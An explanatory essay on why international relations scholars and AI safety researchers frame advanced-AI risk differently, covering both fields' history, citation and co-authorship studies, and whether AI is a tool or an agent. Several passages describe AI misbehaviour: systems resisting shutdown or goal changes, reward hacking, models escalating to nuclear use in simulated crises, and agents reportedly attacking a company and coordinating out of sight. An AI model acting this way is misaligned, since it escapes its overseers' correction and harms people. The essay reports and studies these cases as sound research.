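# Why international relations scholars and AI safety researchers frame the risks of advanced AI differently

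## The two communities and how each came to study AI

Scholars of international relations (IR) and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) safety both study how advanced AI could affect the world, but they seldom build on each other's work. IR scholars study how states and other actors deal with each other, especially in matters of war, power and cooperation. Most who study AI ask how governments will use it and how that use will affect the chance of war and the ranking of the great powers. AI safety researchers try to prevent serious harm from AI systems, especially those that do not do what people intend. Many fear that humans could lose the ability to correct or stop very capable systems. There is much disagreement within each community, and a few people have worked on both sets of questions.

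### What IR brings to a new technology

IR begins with anarchy, which in this field means only that no authority stands above states. No world police force will rescue a government from its neighbours, so each government has to look after its own security. The political scientist Robert Jervis concluded that only a world government could abolish the possibility of war. He added that anarchy directs attention to states as the sources of conflict, rather than to individuals, social classes or bureaucracies. When scholars trained to think this way encounter a new weapon or machine, they ask which state has it.

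The security dilemma, which Jervis set out in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978), follows from anarchy. A state that arms for its own safety makes its neighbours less safe. They cannot verify its motives, so they arm too, and everyone may end up worse off. Jervis modelled the problem as a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating whatever the other does, although both would do better if both cooperated. He argued that cooperation is more likely when cheating can do little damage and when each side expects the other to cooperate. Technology matters because it helps determine whether attack is easier than defence and whether a neighbour can tell a defensive weapon from an offensive one.

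The balance of power is the distribution of military and economic strength among states. IR scholars watch it because a state that pulls ahead may provoke others into arming or allying against it. Deterrence is the attempt to prevent an attack by convincing the potential attacker that the harm it would suffer would outweigh any gain. Thomas Schelling, whose books of the 1960s shaped nuclear strategy, argued that weapons deter an adversary only if it believes the threat to use them, and that leaders can make the threat believable by limiting their own ability to back down.

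Jervis, in *Theories of International Relations*, sorts the field's theorists into realists, liberals and social constructivists. Realists hold that anarchy forces states to fend for themselves and that no government can be sure of another's intentions. They expect cooperation to be fragile because each state worries that its partner will cheat or gain more from the deal. Liberal institutionalists accept that states are self-interested but point out that they deal with each other repeatedly, so a state that is cheated can punish the cheater later. Institutions make punishment easier by linking one agreement to another. In an example from Jenny, an IR doctoral student who posts on an online forum under that name, a state that breaks an arms agreement faces higher tariffs. Constructivists hold that shared ideas and habits produce both anarchy and the "national interest", so both can change.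 For example, nineteenth-century powers counted colonies among their vital interests, but few governments do now.

### How IR scholars came to AI

Much of this theory developed in response to nuclear weapons, and some of the earliest IR work on AI was also concerned with them. John Mallery, a political scientist who also worked in MIT's AI laboratory, presented a paper on the subject at the International Studies Association's annual meeting in 1988. The text now circulates as *Thinking About Foreign Policy* (1994). The RAND Corporation had just given the US Defense Department an "expert system", a program built from hand-written rules, to simulate nuclear confrontations with the Soviet Union. The system had taken about four years to design and deliver to its users, and its developers warned that it was for study only.

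Mallery asked whether such machines would work as intended and how automated decision-makers would affect the international system. He used control theory to answer the second question. Shorter decision times raise a system's "gain", the degree to which it amplifies small disturbances, so automated decision-makers could make a crisis less stable even if they all worked correctly. He compared them with the trading programs that were then amplifying swings in the stock market. Prices eventually limit the swings in a market, but Mallery saw no clear counterpart to price between hostile states. Most later IR writing on AI has pursued the second question, while AI safety researchers came to study a much more ambitious version of the first.

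Few of his colleagues were asking either question. Around 1990, "AI/IR" mostly meant using AI as a research method, by programming rules that imitated how governments make decisions. In *Artificial Intelligence and International Relations*, an overview chapter for a 1991 volume, Schrodt already complained of guilt by association with "the AI hype".

The work that most IR scholars now cite began in the mid-2010s. Kenneth Payne (2015), who studies strategy at King's College London, used the post *Artificial Intelligence versus mission command* to introduce a paper he had written with Kareem Ayoub, then a researcher at Oxford. In the paper, published in 2016, they argued that AI would soon have a profound effect on strategy and upset existing balances of power. Most of the paper concerned narrow AI, meaning systems built for a limited domain, but it also looked ahead to general AI. Payne's post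 discussed "mission command", the British military practice in which commands state what is wanted and subordinates work out how to achieve it. The practice depends on subordinates understanding the intention behind an order, which a machine might not. In a later post, *Strategy, creativity and artificial intelligence*, Payne (2016) expected machines to become good strategists, though not "any time soon", and thought that much would depend on what machines want.

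Michael Horowitz, a political scientist, gave the field its most influential framing in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018). He treated AI as an enabling technology, closer to electricity or the combustion engine than to a missile, and argued that its effect on power would depend on how well armed forces adopt it. He used the aircraft carrier as his model. The Royal Navy invented it in 1918 but at first used its planes to spot for battleships, while the Japanese and American navies changed naval war by using it as a floating airfield. Horowitz argued that if military AI stays close to commercial AI, it will spread fast and early leaders will keep little advantage. If it depends on secret defence research or very expensive computing, countries that are already powerful will gain more power. He cited Bostrom on the dangers of superintelligent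 AI but confined his analysis to narrow systems, which he judged most likely to affect armed forces over the next two decades.

In the same year, Payne (2018) asked whether AI amounted to a revolution in strategic affairs in *Artificial Intelligence*, an article for the journal *Survival*, and also published a book on the evolution of strategy. According to a review from NDU Press (2019), Payne found that technology had never changed strategy's basis in human psychology, even in the nuclear era. AI posed a new problem for that view because a machine that helps make strategy need not share human psychology.

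*Charting AI IR*, Baele and Bukhari's introduction to a collection of short essays by IR scholars, groups the resulting literature under war, strategy, and international law and norms. Much of the work on norms concerns autonomous weapons, including campaigns such as Stop Killer Robots and the slow diplomatic talks under a UN convention on conventional weapons, where states with a technological edge have blocked or diluted new rules. Baele and Bukhari conclude that AI has so far intensified existing rivalries and inequalities more than it has overturned them. In the same collection, Christopher Whyte, Scott Cuomo and Benjamin Jensen warn that IR writing on AI shows the same tendency as the debate over cyber conflict in the 2010s, when scholars inferred what cyberwar would look like from the technology's features, with little evidence, and talk of a "cyber Pearl Harbor" was common.

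### Where AI safety came from

In 1960 Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, warned that the catastrophe of machine dominance "comes nearer and nearer" as machines grow more capable, in a passage reprinted in Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety*. A community formed around this concern in the early 2000s, largely outside computer science departments. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer, had founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000. By 2001 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom was writing about existential risks, those that threaten human extinction or the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects, according to *The Misfit Prodigy*, a chapter on his career. In 2003 he described the "paperclip maximiser", an AI system that is given the task of making paperclips, improves itself and eventually turns everything within reach into paperclips.

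Three terms from this literature recur in nearly every later debate. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans in nearly every domain. Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its designers or users intend. Payne's commander, who states an intention and hopes the subordinate has understood it, faces a mild version of the same problem.

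*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gives the standard two-part argument for why a misaligned system would be dangerous and not merely useless. The first part, the "orthogonality thesis", holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. By intelligence Bostrom meant skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, so a very intelligent system could have counting grains of sand as its only final goal. The thesis concerns what is possible in principle, and Bostrom added that it does not show how easy it would be to give a machine any particular goal.

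The other part is the "instrumental convergence thesis", which holds that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain means, whatever their final goals, because those means are useful for a wide range of goals and situations. An agent with a goal that lies in the future can usually do more to achieve it by continuing to exist, so it has a reason to keep itself running even if it places no value on its own existence. By the same reasoning, it should resist changes to its goal, because a later version of itself with a different goal would stop working for the present one. Bostrom allowed exceptions, such as an agent altering its own goals to win the trust of a bargaining partner. He credited the idea to the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, who had written of "basic AI drives". But he disliked the word "drive", observing that people have no drive to file tax returns yet do so because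 it serves most of their other aims.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom brought these arguments to a wide readership and suggested that the first project to build such a system might gain power over all its rivals. Technical researchers then developed a research programme from these arguments. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace this step to a 2016 paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The five problems it named included "reward hacking", where a system scores well in a way its designers did not want, and the difficulty of supervising systems whose work humans cannot easily check. In the same year, the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded a centre for alignment research at Berkeley.

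Most of the work has since moved to AI companies and non-profits, as Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* recounts. Much of the non-profits' money comes from donors with ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to direct money where it does the most good and that took up AI risk early. One such donor is Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), Transformer's main funder, which has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on advanced AI. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues describe the result as an "epistemic community", with common values and its own ways of producing knowledge, including web forums, forecasting and prize competitions. Its members disagree about where the field ends. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that defining AI safety as any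 research that aims to reduce harm from AI fits poorly with how researchers and organisations in the field talk about it.

The community's central worry reached a much larger public in May 2023. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the methods behind modern AI, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

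### One crisis, analysed twice

Suppose two nuclear-armed states confront each other over territory, and one has installed a highly capable AI system in its crisis headquarters. The system reads the intelligence, forecasts the rival's moves and recommends responses. Because time is short, it may also direct drones and cyber defences on its own, while the leaders keep the nuclear decision for themselves. Payne made a similar distinction in the Axios article *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), saying that nobody is giving chatbots control of missiles but that they already advise human strategists.

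*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) offers some evidence on how such advisers might behave. Three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. On each turn, a model announced an intention and then privately chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. Both sides made nuclear threats or displays in 95% of the games. Nuclear use was less common, but each model used tactical nuclear weapons in well over half of its games. Only one model deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, and it did so once. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

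An IR scholar would start with the rival government. Its leaders see that their opponent can now react faster, and they cannot tell whether the system is meant for defense or for preparing an attack. They may shorten their own decision times or delegate authority to their own machines, which is the security dilemma plus Mallery's rising gain. The scholar would also ask what the delegation signals. By Schelling's logic, a government makes its threats more credible by giving up some control, but in Payne's games high credibility on both sides sped up the conflict, and threats provoked escalation more often than compliance. A liberal institutionalist might look for an agreement between the two governments on what machines should not control, and a realist would expect both to cheat on it. In all of these analyses, the system does roughly what its owners want, and the danger comes from how the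 two governments act toward each other.

An AI safety researcher would start with the headquarters that owns the system and ask what goal the system actually learned in training and how anyone could tell. If it learned to pursue only victory in the crisis, Bostrom's argument implies that it would treat an order to stand down as an obstacle, and the officers who might give that order see only the intelligence the system passes on. The researcher would also read Payne's results differently. GPT-5.2 was almost passive in games without a deadline, using tactical nuclear weapons in only 17% of them, but it used them in every game with a deadline. Payne notes that deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so time pressure may not be the whole cause. Still, a tester who had seen only the games without deadlines would have approved the model as a cautious adviser. Claude's actions matched its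 announcements 84% of the time when stakes were low, but it regularly went further than it had announced once nuclear weapons were in play. The game allowed bluffing against an enemy, so this does not prove that Claude would deceive its own side, though it does show some skill at deception. The researcher would want better tests, monitoring and a reliable way to switch the system off, even if the rival state had no AI.

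## Who cites whom: evidence that the literatures are separate

It is hard to establish how often IR scholars and AI safety researchers cite each other. The clearest evidence comes from IR scholars' reviews of their own field. Network studies of AI safety are more precise, but they measure its ties to AI ethics, or ties between institutions, rather than its ties to IR.

### What IR's own reviews cover

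Baele and Bukhari open their introduction to the forum "AI IR", published in *International Studies Review* in June 2024, with a 2022 survey of 480 AI researchers. In it, 73% agreed that AI automation is likely to change society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and more than a third found it plausible that AI could cause a catastrophe this century on the scale of all-out nuclear war. Baele and Bukhari do not specify whether states would cause this catastrophe with AI or AI systems would cause it against everyone's wishes. The forum is almost entirely about what states and other political actors do with AI. Its essays cover AI on the battlefield, deepfakes as a weapon of information warfare, the difference between human and machine judgement in strategy, and the gap between rich and poor countries.

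Loss of control to a misaligned AGI comes up in one sentence. Eugenio Garcia, a Brazilian diplomat who wrote the forum's conclusion, cites Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* when he says that states may eventually need to coordinate in case AGI arrives with little or no alignment with human preferences. In other passages, machines do what nobody wants because they are too crude for their job. Baele and Bukhari mention automated chains of decisions that could escalate a nuclear crisis, and quote a warning that the greatest danger is to overlook the limitations of current AI. AI safety researchers worry about such failures too, but their distinctive fear is that a system will be too capable for anyone to correct.

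The contributors draw on AI research for what AI can do and how people could misuse it, but they take very little from the literature on alignment. They cite DeepMind's work on the board game Diplomacy, programs that beat professionals at poker and StarCraft, and a Google method for linking several models through ordinary language. They also cite OpenAI's assessment of the social effects of its language models, and a drug-discovery team whose model found thousands of unknown neurotoxic agents. The reference list includes a chapter by Bostrom and Yudkowsky on the ethics of AI, but no contributor discusses it.

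Payne's essay in the forum shows how this separation can keep relevant arguments from readers. He contrasts human intelligence, which evolution shaped for survival and reproduction, with today's AI, which has no innate imperative to do either. Bostrom argues in his instrumental convergence thesis that a system with a goal can try to keep itself running without such an imperative. Payne may have good reasons to doubt that argument, but his essay does not mention it.

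A second review, Bode's *AI Technologies and International Relations*, reaches similar conclusions. It asks whether IR scholars who write about AI still rely on the field's established concepts. Bode finds that the literature is older than one might expect and centres on four themes: the balance of power, disinformation, governance and ethics. Most of this work uses familiar IR ideas. She also identifies three emerging themes, in which scholars rethink what technology is, look beyond the "AI arms race", and examine actors other than states, such as companies. Loss of control is not one of the seven themes, although the work on rethinking technology could perhaps accommodate it.

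Bode cites Jervis's 1978 article on the security dilemma but nothing by Bostrom, Russell or Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher who has written at length on whether AI systems might seek power. She does cite *AI Governance*, a research agenda that the political scientist Allan Dafoe published at Oxford in 2018. Her review comes closest to the AI safety literature when she discusses governance.

The two literatures can use the same words with different meanings. Several of the works that Bode cites are about "human control", and Garcia also uses the phrase. In the debate over autonomous weapons, human control means that a person rather than a machine decides to use force. In AI safety, it means that people can still correct or stop a system that might resist them. A weapon could meet the first standard in every engagement while the model that advises its commanders fails the second. Anyone who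 searched IR journals for "control" would find many articles and could easily overestimate how much the two fields share.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) also write, in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, that IR scholars have concentrated overwhelmingly on narrow AI. They have an interest in saying so, since their paper sets out to fill the gap, but both reviews support their claim.

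The reviews miss some exceptions. In a 2019 chapter in a volume on AI safety, Maurizio Tinnirello analysed AI and global hegemony using offensive realism, the theory that great powers seek dominance because they can never be sure of their safety. Baele and Bukhari's forum cites a later book that Tinnirello edited but not this chapter. In 2024 the political scientist Daniel Deudney and Devanshu Singh wrote about how a republic could keep control of a superintelligence. So some IR work on the subject existed by the time the forum appeared, though little of it was in the journals where IR scholars usually look.

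### What the network studies measure

Roytburg and Miller measured how often AI safety researchers coauthor papers with researchers in AI ethics, the field that studies present harms such as bias and unfair treatment. They collected 102,329 papers from 2020 to 2025 from twelve conferences, most of them on machine learning and language processing. They searched the papers for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords and had a language model check the matches, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. They classified a paper as "pure" safety or "pure" ethics if all its keywords came from one list, and only 609 papers (9.5%) mixed the two.

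They then built a network of the 4,564 authors who had at least two papers, linking any two who had written a paper together. Of these links, 83.1% were between authors in the same group. If safety and ethics authors had chosen their co-authors at random, about half of the links would have been within the same group.

In the network, 51% of authors had used keywords from both lists, so they belonged to neither pure group. Roytburg and Miller report within-group shares of 83.1% overall, 73.5% for safety and 68.2% for ethics. These three numbers are exactly consistent if the calculation included only two groups, so Roytburg and Miller seem to have either left out the mixed authors or assigned each of them to one group. If they left them out, they removed the people most likely to connect the two fields, which makes the gap look wider than it is.

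Roytburg and Miller also conclude that contact between the fields depends on a few brokers. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths from a safety author to an ethics author, where each step links two co-authors. But when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the top 1% still lay on 52.9% of the paths, so the dependence on brokers is only a little stronger than chance would produce. Most co-authorship networks contain a few very prolific people through whom most paths run.

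The same goes for how fragile the links are. When they removed the 200 best-connected authors, the share of paths that ran through the top 5% fell from 88.1% to 50.8%. With shuffled labels, it fell by almost the same amount, from 86.4% to 47.5%. (Their abstract describes the top 5% as papers, but the results count authors.) Reach is a better sign of separation. Within five steps, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs are connected, against 21.5% in a randomly labelled network. The gap is real, but much less dramatic than a reader would expect from the headline figure.

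This study does not cover IR, so a political scientist who published only in *International Security* would not appear in its data. If safety and ethics researchers seldom write together despite publishing at many of the same conferences, joint papers between safety researchers and IR scholars are probably even rarer, though Roytburg and Miller did not measure this.

*What holds AI safety together?*, a post by social science doctoral students at Columbia University, looks at ties inside AI safety. The students collected 200 papers from 2015 to 2025, with 1,815 authors from 363 institutions. They chose the papers by hand to capture the works that practitioners regard as the canon. They started from landmark papers, followed social media, web forums and the publications of prominent researchers, and checked their selection against four expert reading lists.

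More than 95% of the authors belong to a single connected network. Those who listed different affiliations on different papers make up less than 10% of all authors but over 60% of the top quarter for "betweenness", a measure of how often a person lies on the shortest path between two others. Most of them changed jobs in mid-career, often between universities and companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind produced the most papers but were less central than the elite universities because they worked more among themselves. The students call AI safety a "trading zone", where universities, companies and non-profits exchange knowledge, money and computing power while remaining independent.

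Readers of the post found the sample too small. One pointed out that a single fellowship programme, MATS, had contributed to about 185 papers, nearly as many as the whole collection. Such programmes use mentors from universities, which may make universities look more central than they are. The sample was also drawn from a community's own reading lists, which seldom include outsiders, so the method is likely to find a close-knit community whether or not one exists. With about nine authors per paper, a few shared names are also enough to link most of the collection.

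The students also considered counting citations but decided against it, because a citation can be praise or criticism and they could not find a convincing way to compare old and new work in such a fast-moving field. Roytburg and Miller avoided citations for similar reasons, so neither study shows who reads whom, even within AI safety.

### AI safety as an epistemic community

Ahmed and colleagues' study of AI safety is qualitative and does not count the field's ties to other disciplines. But the term they use, "epistemic community", has a long history in IR. In 1992, the political scientist Peter Haas gave the term its standard definition in IR, as a network of experts who share values, beliefs about causes, tests of what counts as knowledge, and a policy goal. Such networks matter in world politics because governments turn to them when they do not understand a problem. The usual example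 is the scientists who shaped environmental agreements in the 1970s and 1980s.

In the government thesis *Existential Risk*, Kalish (2025) applies the theory of epistemic communities to AI safety in the United States and China between 2015 and 2024. Kalish finds that AI safety has many of the features of an epistemic community and asks why it has had no lasting influence on policy in either country. In the United States, the Biden administration was at first open to safety regulation, but political fragmentation and pressure to deregulate followed. China's government supported principles of AI ethics and gave experts a place in its institutions, but it put ideological conformity and national security first. Kalish concludes that great-power competition can push aside even a strong community of experts when the experts' advice conflicts with what states want.

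The conclusion is realist, but the evidence leaves room for others. The thesis covers only two countries over ten years, and they were competing with each other throughout, so it has no country outside the rivalry to compare them with. Company lobbying or a change of president might have contributed as much as the rivalry to the regulatory setbacks in the United States. Kalish does show one way IR theory can engage with AI safety, which is to explain what happened to the movement without having to decide whether it is right about AI.

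### A small count of references

Reference lists give a rough idea of who reads whom. The table below covers four documents about AI and international politics. The first two are the 2024 forum and the paper by Rendall and colleagues. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) is a volume commissioned by the RAND Corporation and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, and most of its contributors are political scientists. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) is a preprint from the AI safety side on competition to build superintelligence.

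Three of the six landmark works are from AI safety: Bostrom's *Superintelligence*; Russell's *Human Compatible*, which argues that machines should remain uncertain about what humans want; and Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which breaks the case for catastrophe into steps and estimates the probability of each. The other three are from IR: Jervis on the security dilemma, Horowitz on AI and the balance of power, and James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War*. Fearon asked why states fight when both would be better off settling. His main answers were that they hide or misjudge their strength, and that they cannot trust each other to keep a bargain.

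**Landmark works in the references of four documents (own count)**

| Landmark work | Baele and Bukhari (whole forum) | Kreps and colleagues | Katzke and Futerman | Rendall and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom 2014 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Russell 2019 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Carlsmith 2022 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Jervis 1978 | No | Yes | Yes | Not checked |
| Fearon 1995 | No | No | No | Yes |
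| Horowitz 2018 | Yes | No | No | Yes |

*A later revision of a work counts as the same work.*

Together, the forum and the RAND volume cite only one of the three safety works, in Garcia's sentence on alignment. This fits the idea that the literatures are separate, but the two documents also cite only two of the three IR works, one each. Short pieces on a new subject leave out many classics, including those from their own field, so a missing title is weak evidence of separation.

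A missing citation doesn't show that a scholar hasn't read a work. Fearon wrote a chapter for the RAND volume and Horowitz was one of its editors, yet the list includes neither man's landmark work, which each of them obviously knows. It has an older methodological essay by Fearon and more recent pieces by Horowitz. An IR scholar may also know Bostrom's book well and see no need to cite it.

Six titles are also too few to show the links in more specialised work. The reference lists of Kreps and colleagues and Katzke and Futerman share at least seven works. Besides Jervis's article, these include two studies by IR scholars of when arms control can work, a report on verifying agreements about AI development from Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and a RAND study of how to protect AI models from theft. The RAND volume also cites Anthropic's safety policy and a paper on "safety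 cases", which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Political scientists and AI safety researchers already draw on many of the same sources about how to check that a rival is keeping an agreement. They have less in common on why a system might stop obeying its owner.

The four documents are not a random sample. Two are included because their authors draw on both fields, and only a count across hundreds of articles could show how unusual that is.

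### Why the gap persists

One obvious reason is that the two communities publish in different places. IR scholars build their reputations on journal articles and university press books. Much of AI safety's important work first appears as preprints, company reports or posts on forums such as LessWrong, where a scholar who searches only journals will not find it. Roytburg and Miller themselves left preprints out, partly because nobody had reviewed them. But different venues have not always kept writers from citing such work. Contributors to the 2024 forum cited at least eight preprints, on subjects such as language models and deepfake detection, when they wanted to know what AI could do. In the other direction, a preprint by Katzke and Futerman draws heavily on IR theory, with references to Jervis, Schelling and the realist Kenneth Waltz.

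Publication delay harms IR's account of current AI more than its knowledge of AI safety. Payne writes in the forum that a year earlier he would have ended his essay by claiming that strategy was beyond machines, but new language models changed his mind. He tries out DALL-E and GPT-3, but GPT-4 was already more than a year old when the issue appeared in June 2024. Rendall and colleagues, by contrast, cite newspaper reports from September 2026 in a paper from the same year. A slow journal will always be behind on what the latest model can do, but the forum's contributors had plenty of time to read Bostrom's book, which was ten years old when the forum came out. Delay also cannot explain why Katzke and Futerman do not cite Fearon's 1995 article.

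Money is a more promising explanation, since most university departments of political science do not depend on the donors who support AI safety research. The RAND volume is a useful test because donors to the RAND initiative that helped commission it include Open Philanthropy, Good Ventures and Jaan Tallinn, all major funders of AI safety. RAND states that its donors have no influence over its findings. With that support, five scholars with doctorates in politics or international relations wrote about AGI, a subject most of their colleagues had not addressed. But the volume still cites none of the three safety landmarks. Funding seems able to change what IR scholars write about, but it seems to have less effect on what they read.

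Hiring probably matters as well, though the evidence is thin. A young political scientist who needs articles in political science journals has little to gain from a well-argued forum post, and a company that builds AI has little reason to hire a theorist of alliances. The job changes recorded in *What holds AI safety together?* are mostly between universities, companies and non-profits that already work on AI. Dafoe is an exception. The reference list of Kreps and colleagues includes both an article he co-wrote for the *European Journal of International Security*, on AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity, and Google DeepMind's 2025 announcement of changes to its safety framework, on which he is the first-named author. His career shows that people can move between the fields, but not how many others would like to and are deterred by the risk.

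The deepest of these obstacles may be disagreement over what counts as evidence. Navaie (2026) argues in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that alignment researchers have an unusual burden of proof. Most AI researchers want to show that a system can do something and judge it by its average performance, but alignment researchers have to show that a system will not do something terrible, even under pressure. They also have to rule out that it behaves well only because it detects a test. A success rate of 99.9% is weak evidence of safety, because the danger may lie in the remaining 0.1%. Researchers cannot run the decisive experiment if failure would be a catastrophe, so they have to rely on indirect signs, small-scale tests and arguments about what capable systems would do.

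IR scholars have reasons to be wary of such arguments. Many of them work from past wars, crises and treaties, and there has been no superintelligence takeover to study. Navaie's pilot study of ten alignment papers gives them further grounds for doubt. None of the papers cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external test of its main claim, although nine discussed their limitations at some length. Only one person coded the sample, which is so small that the true share of papers with independent checks could be as high as about 28%. The measure is also harsh, since a new paper can rarely cite a replication of itself. Even so, a reader trained to trust findings that others have confirmed would want more outside confirmation than these papers cite.

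However, IR scholars do not always wait for real cases before making claims. In the 2024 forum, Baele admits that forecasts about AI in information warfare still rest on hypothetical scenarios, then predicts that these scenarios will "undoubtedly come to life". Schelling and the other nuclear strategists built a theory around a war between nuclear powers that has never taken place. So a lack of precedents cannot fully explain why IR scholars leave superintelligence aside. Fearon offers another reason in the RAND volume, in a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote. He asks how anyone can usefully define something that, by hypothesis, nobody can yet conceive of. Nuclear strategists did not face this problem, because they knew what a bomb was and who would decide to drop it.

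## Whether AI is a tool or an agent

A bomb has no goals, so nuclear strategists only had to study the goals of the people who controlled it. International relations scholars can study AI in the same way if it is a tool. But if some AI systems are agents, or soon will be, a theory that covers only governments leaves out actors with their own goals. Many disagreements between the two communities come from different assumptions about whether AI is a tool or an agent, which often neither side states.

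### What the two words mean

A tool's effects follow from its user's aims, except when the user makes a mistake or the tool is defective. When a missile destroys a barracks, investigators ask who fired it and why, but if it hits a school, they ask whether the crew chose the wrong target or the guidance failed. An agent chooses actions that lead towards its own goals. Someone else may have given it those goals, but they count as its own because they still guide its behaviour when its user wants something different.

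Carlsmith (2021) defines agency more exactly in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*. A system engages in "agentic planning" if it uses a model of the world to form plans that serve some objective, and carries them out. It doesn't have to be conscious, plan all the time or have a single fixed objective. It only has to fit this pattern closely enough that observers can predict its behaviour by assuming it plans this way. By this standard, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo is an agent because it plans its moves to win, but a thermostat is not. A language model that writes a business plan on request isn't an agent either, unless it chooses its words to bring about some further result.

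A system can be both an agent and a tool. AlphaGo plans as an agent does, but its users can safely treat it as a tool because they share its goal of winning. The distinction starts to matter when a system's goals differ from its user's.

Agency also differs from autonomy, which is the ability to operate without human input. A landmine is autonomous in this sense but has no goals. Moral agency requires more than goals, because a moral agent must be able to weigh reasons and so deserve blame. A guard dog has goals, but people don't consider it guilty of a crime when it bites someone. Legal responsibility is a separate question, decided by legislators and courts. They can make the dog's owner pay, and they can fine a company even though it has no feelings. An AI system could therefore be a dangerous agent without being morally or legally responsible for what it does.

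### Agency in IR theory

Toni Erskine, a theorist of international politics, examined these distinctions for an IR readership in 2024. She describes three kinds of moral agent. Individual human beings are the familiar kind. Institutions can also qualify if they have an identity beyond that of their members, can commit themselves to decisions some members oppose, and can carry out and review those decisions. Most states meet these conditions, but the G7 does not because it has no formal procedure for deciding as a body. The third kind, "synthetic" moral agents, would be machines, and none exists yet.

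Erskine holds that present AI systems are tools of the people and states that use them, because they lack what she calls reflexive autonomy. A machine's acts would count as its own only if it could evaluate and revise the code that guides it and act for its own reasons. The Phalanx, a naval defence system, can find, track and fire at targets without a human, but it falls far short of this standard, and its plans remain those of its engineers and operators.

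Erskine is more concerned with the people who use machines than with machines that escape control. Operators tend to accept a computer's answer without checking it, a habit known as automation bias, and may then feel that the decision was not theirs.

She also complains that IR is poorly prepared for the subject because it has seldom examined agency closely. Prominent theories model the state as a perfectly rational individual, with little defence of the analogy. Many of the same theorists treated international organisations as instruments of their member states rather than as actors. Other scholars have since come to see these organisations as actors. That dispute closely resembles the one about AI, since both concern whether something that states built for their own purposes can acquire purposes that none of them gave it.

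IR theorists already work with agents that have no single mind. Alexander Wendt, a leading constructivist, wrote that "states are people too", though he later worried that a state without collective consciousness would be a person only in a weak sense. Most realists do not require consciousness. They treat the state as a purposive actor because doing so helps them predict what it will do. Carlsmith applies nearly the same test to machines, so a realist would find it hard to count states as agents but not an AI system that plans.

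A state still differs from a machine. Carlsmith counts states and companies as human agents because human abilities limit them and human values guide them in important ways. A general can refuse an order and an official can leak it, but an organisation made up entirely of AI systems might have no such checks.

Erskine's test also does not address the central worry of AI safety. A machine must be able to question its goals to pass the test, but according to Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, a goal-directed system will try to protect its goals from change. A system that could never question its goal would fail Erskine's test, and might be more dangerous for that reason. Her argument gives good reasons not to blame AI systems, but it does not show that they cannot be an independent source of danger.

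### The argument for misaligned power-seeking

Carlsmith's full argument has six premises. By 2070, it will be possible to build AI systems that plan, understand how power works and outperform the best humans at tasks such as research or hacking. There will be strong incentives to build them. Building aligned ones will be much harder than building misaligned ones that still look attractive enough to use. Some of the misaligned systems will seek power over humans. Their power-seeking will grow until humanity has permanently lost control. That loss will be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith put the probability that all six premises are true at about 5% in 2021 and raised it to more than 10% a year later.

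Most of the dispute concerns four claims within this argument. One is that training produces goal-directed behaviour. Developers reward a system for completing tasks, which favours whatever internal processes help it do so, often including planning. Thorstad (*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, 2026) points out that many arguments about AI risk assume that AI systems have goals and optimise them, an assumption that may not be obviously true. Carlsmith's definition avoids part of this objection, since a system can plan without maximising anything.

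Recent events have also weakened the objection. In February 2026, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote in the second *International AI Safety Report* that AI agents could not yet work on their own for the long periods that a loss of control would require. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published that August by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, describes how OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, over several days and coordinated on a message board that nobody had approved. Such behaviour is hard to describe without mentioning what the agents were trying to achieve.

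The next claim is that a system's goals may differ from those its designers intended. One cause is reward hacking. Thorstad cites an agent that was rewarded for seeing few dry tomato plants and learned to put a bucket over its head. A system can also draw the wrong lesson from correct rewards. Bengio and colleagues describe an agent that learned to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

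Thorstad accepts these examples but doubts that they support the conclusion. A system that valued green tea slightly too much would be misaligned but not dangerous. The argument works only if a system's goals are so far from human ones that it would accept disempowering humanity to achieve them. The known examples mostly involve very simple systems, and Thorstad thinks that language models understand people too well to make comparable mistakes. He asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible. When he asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research, it refused on moral grounds.

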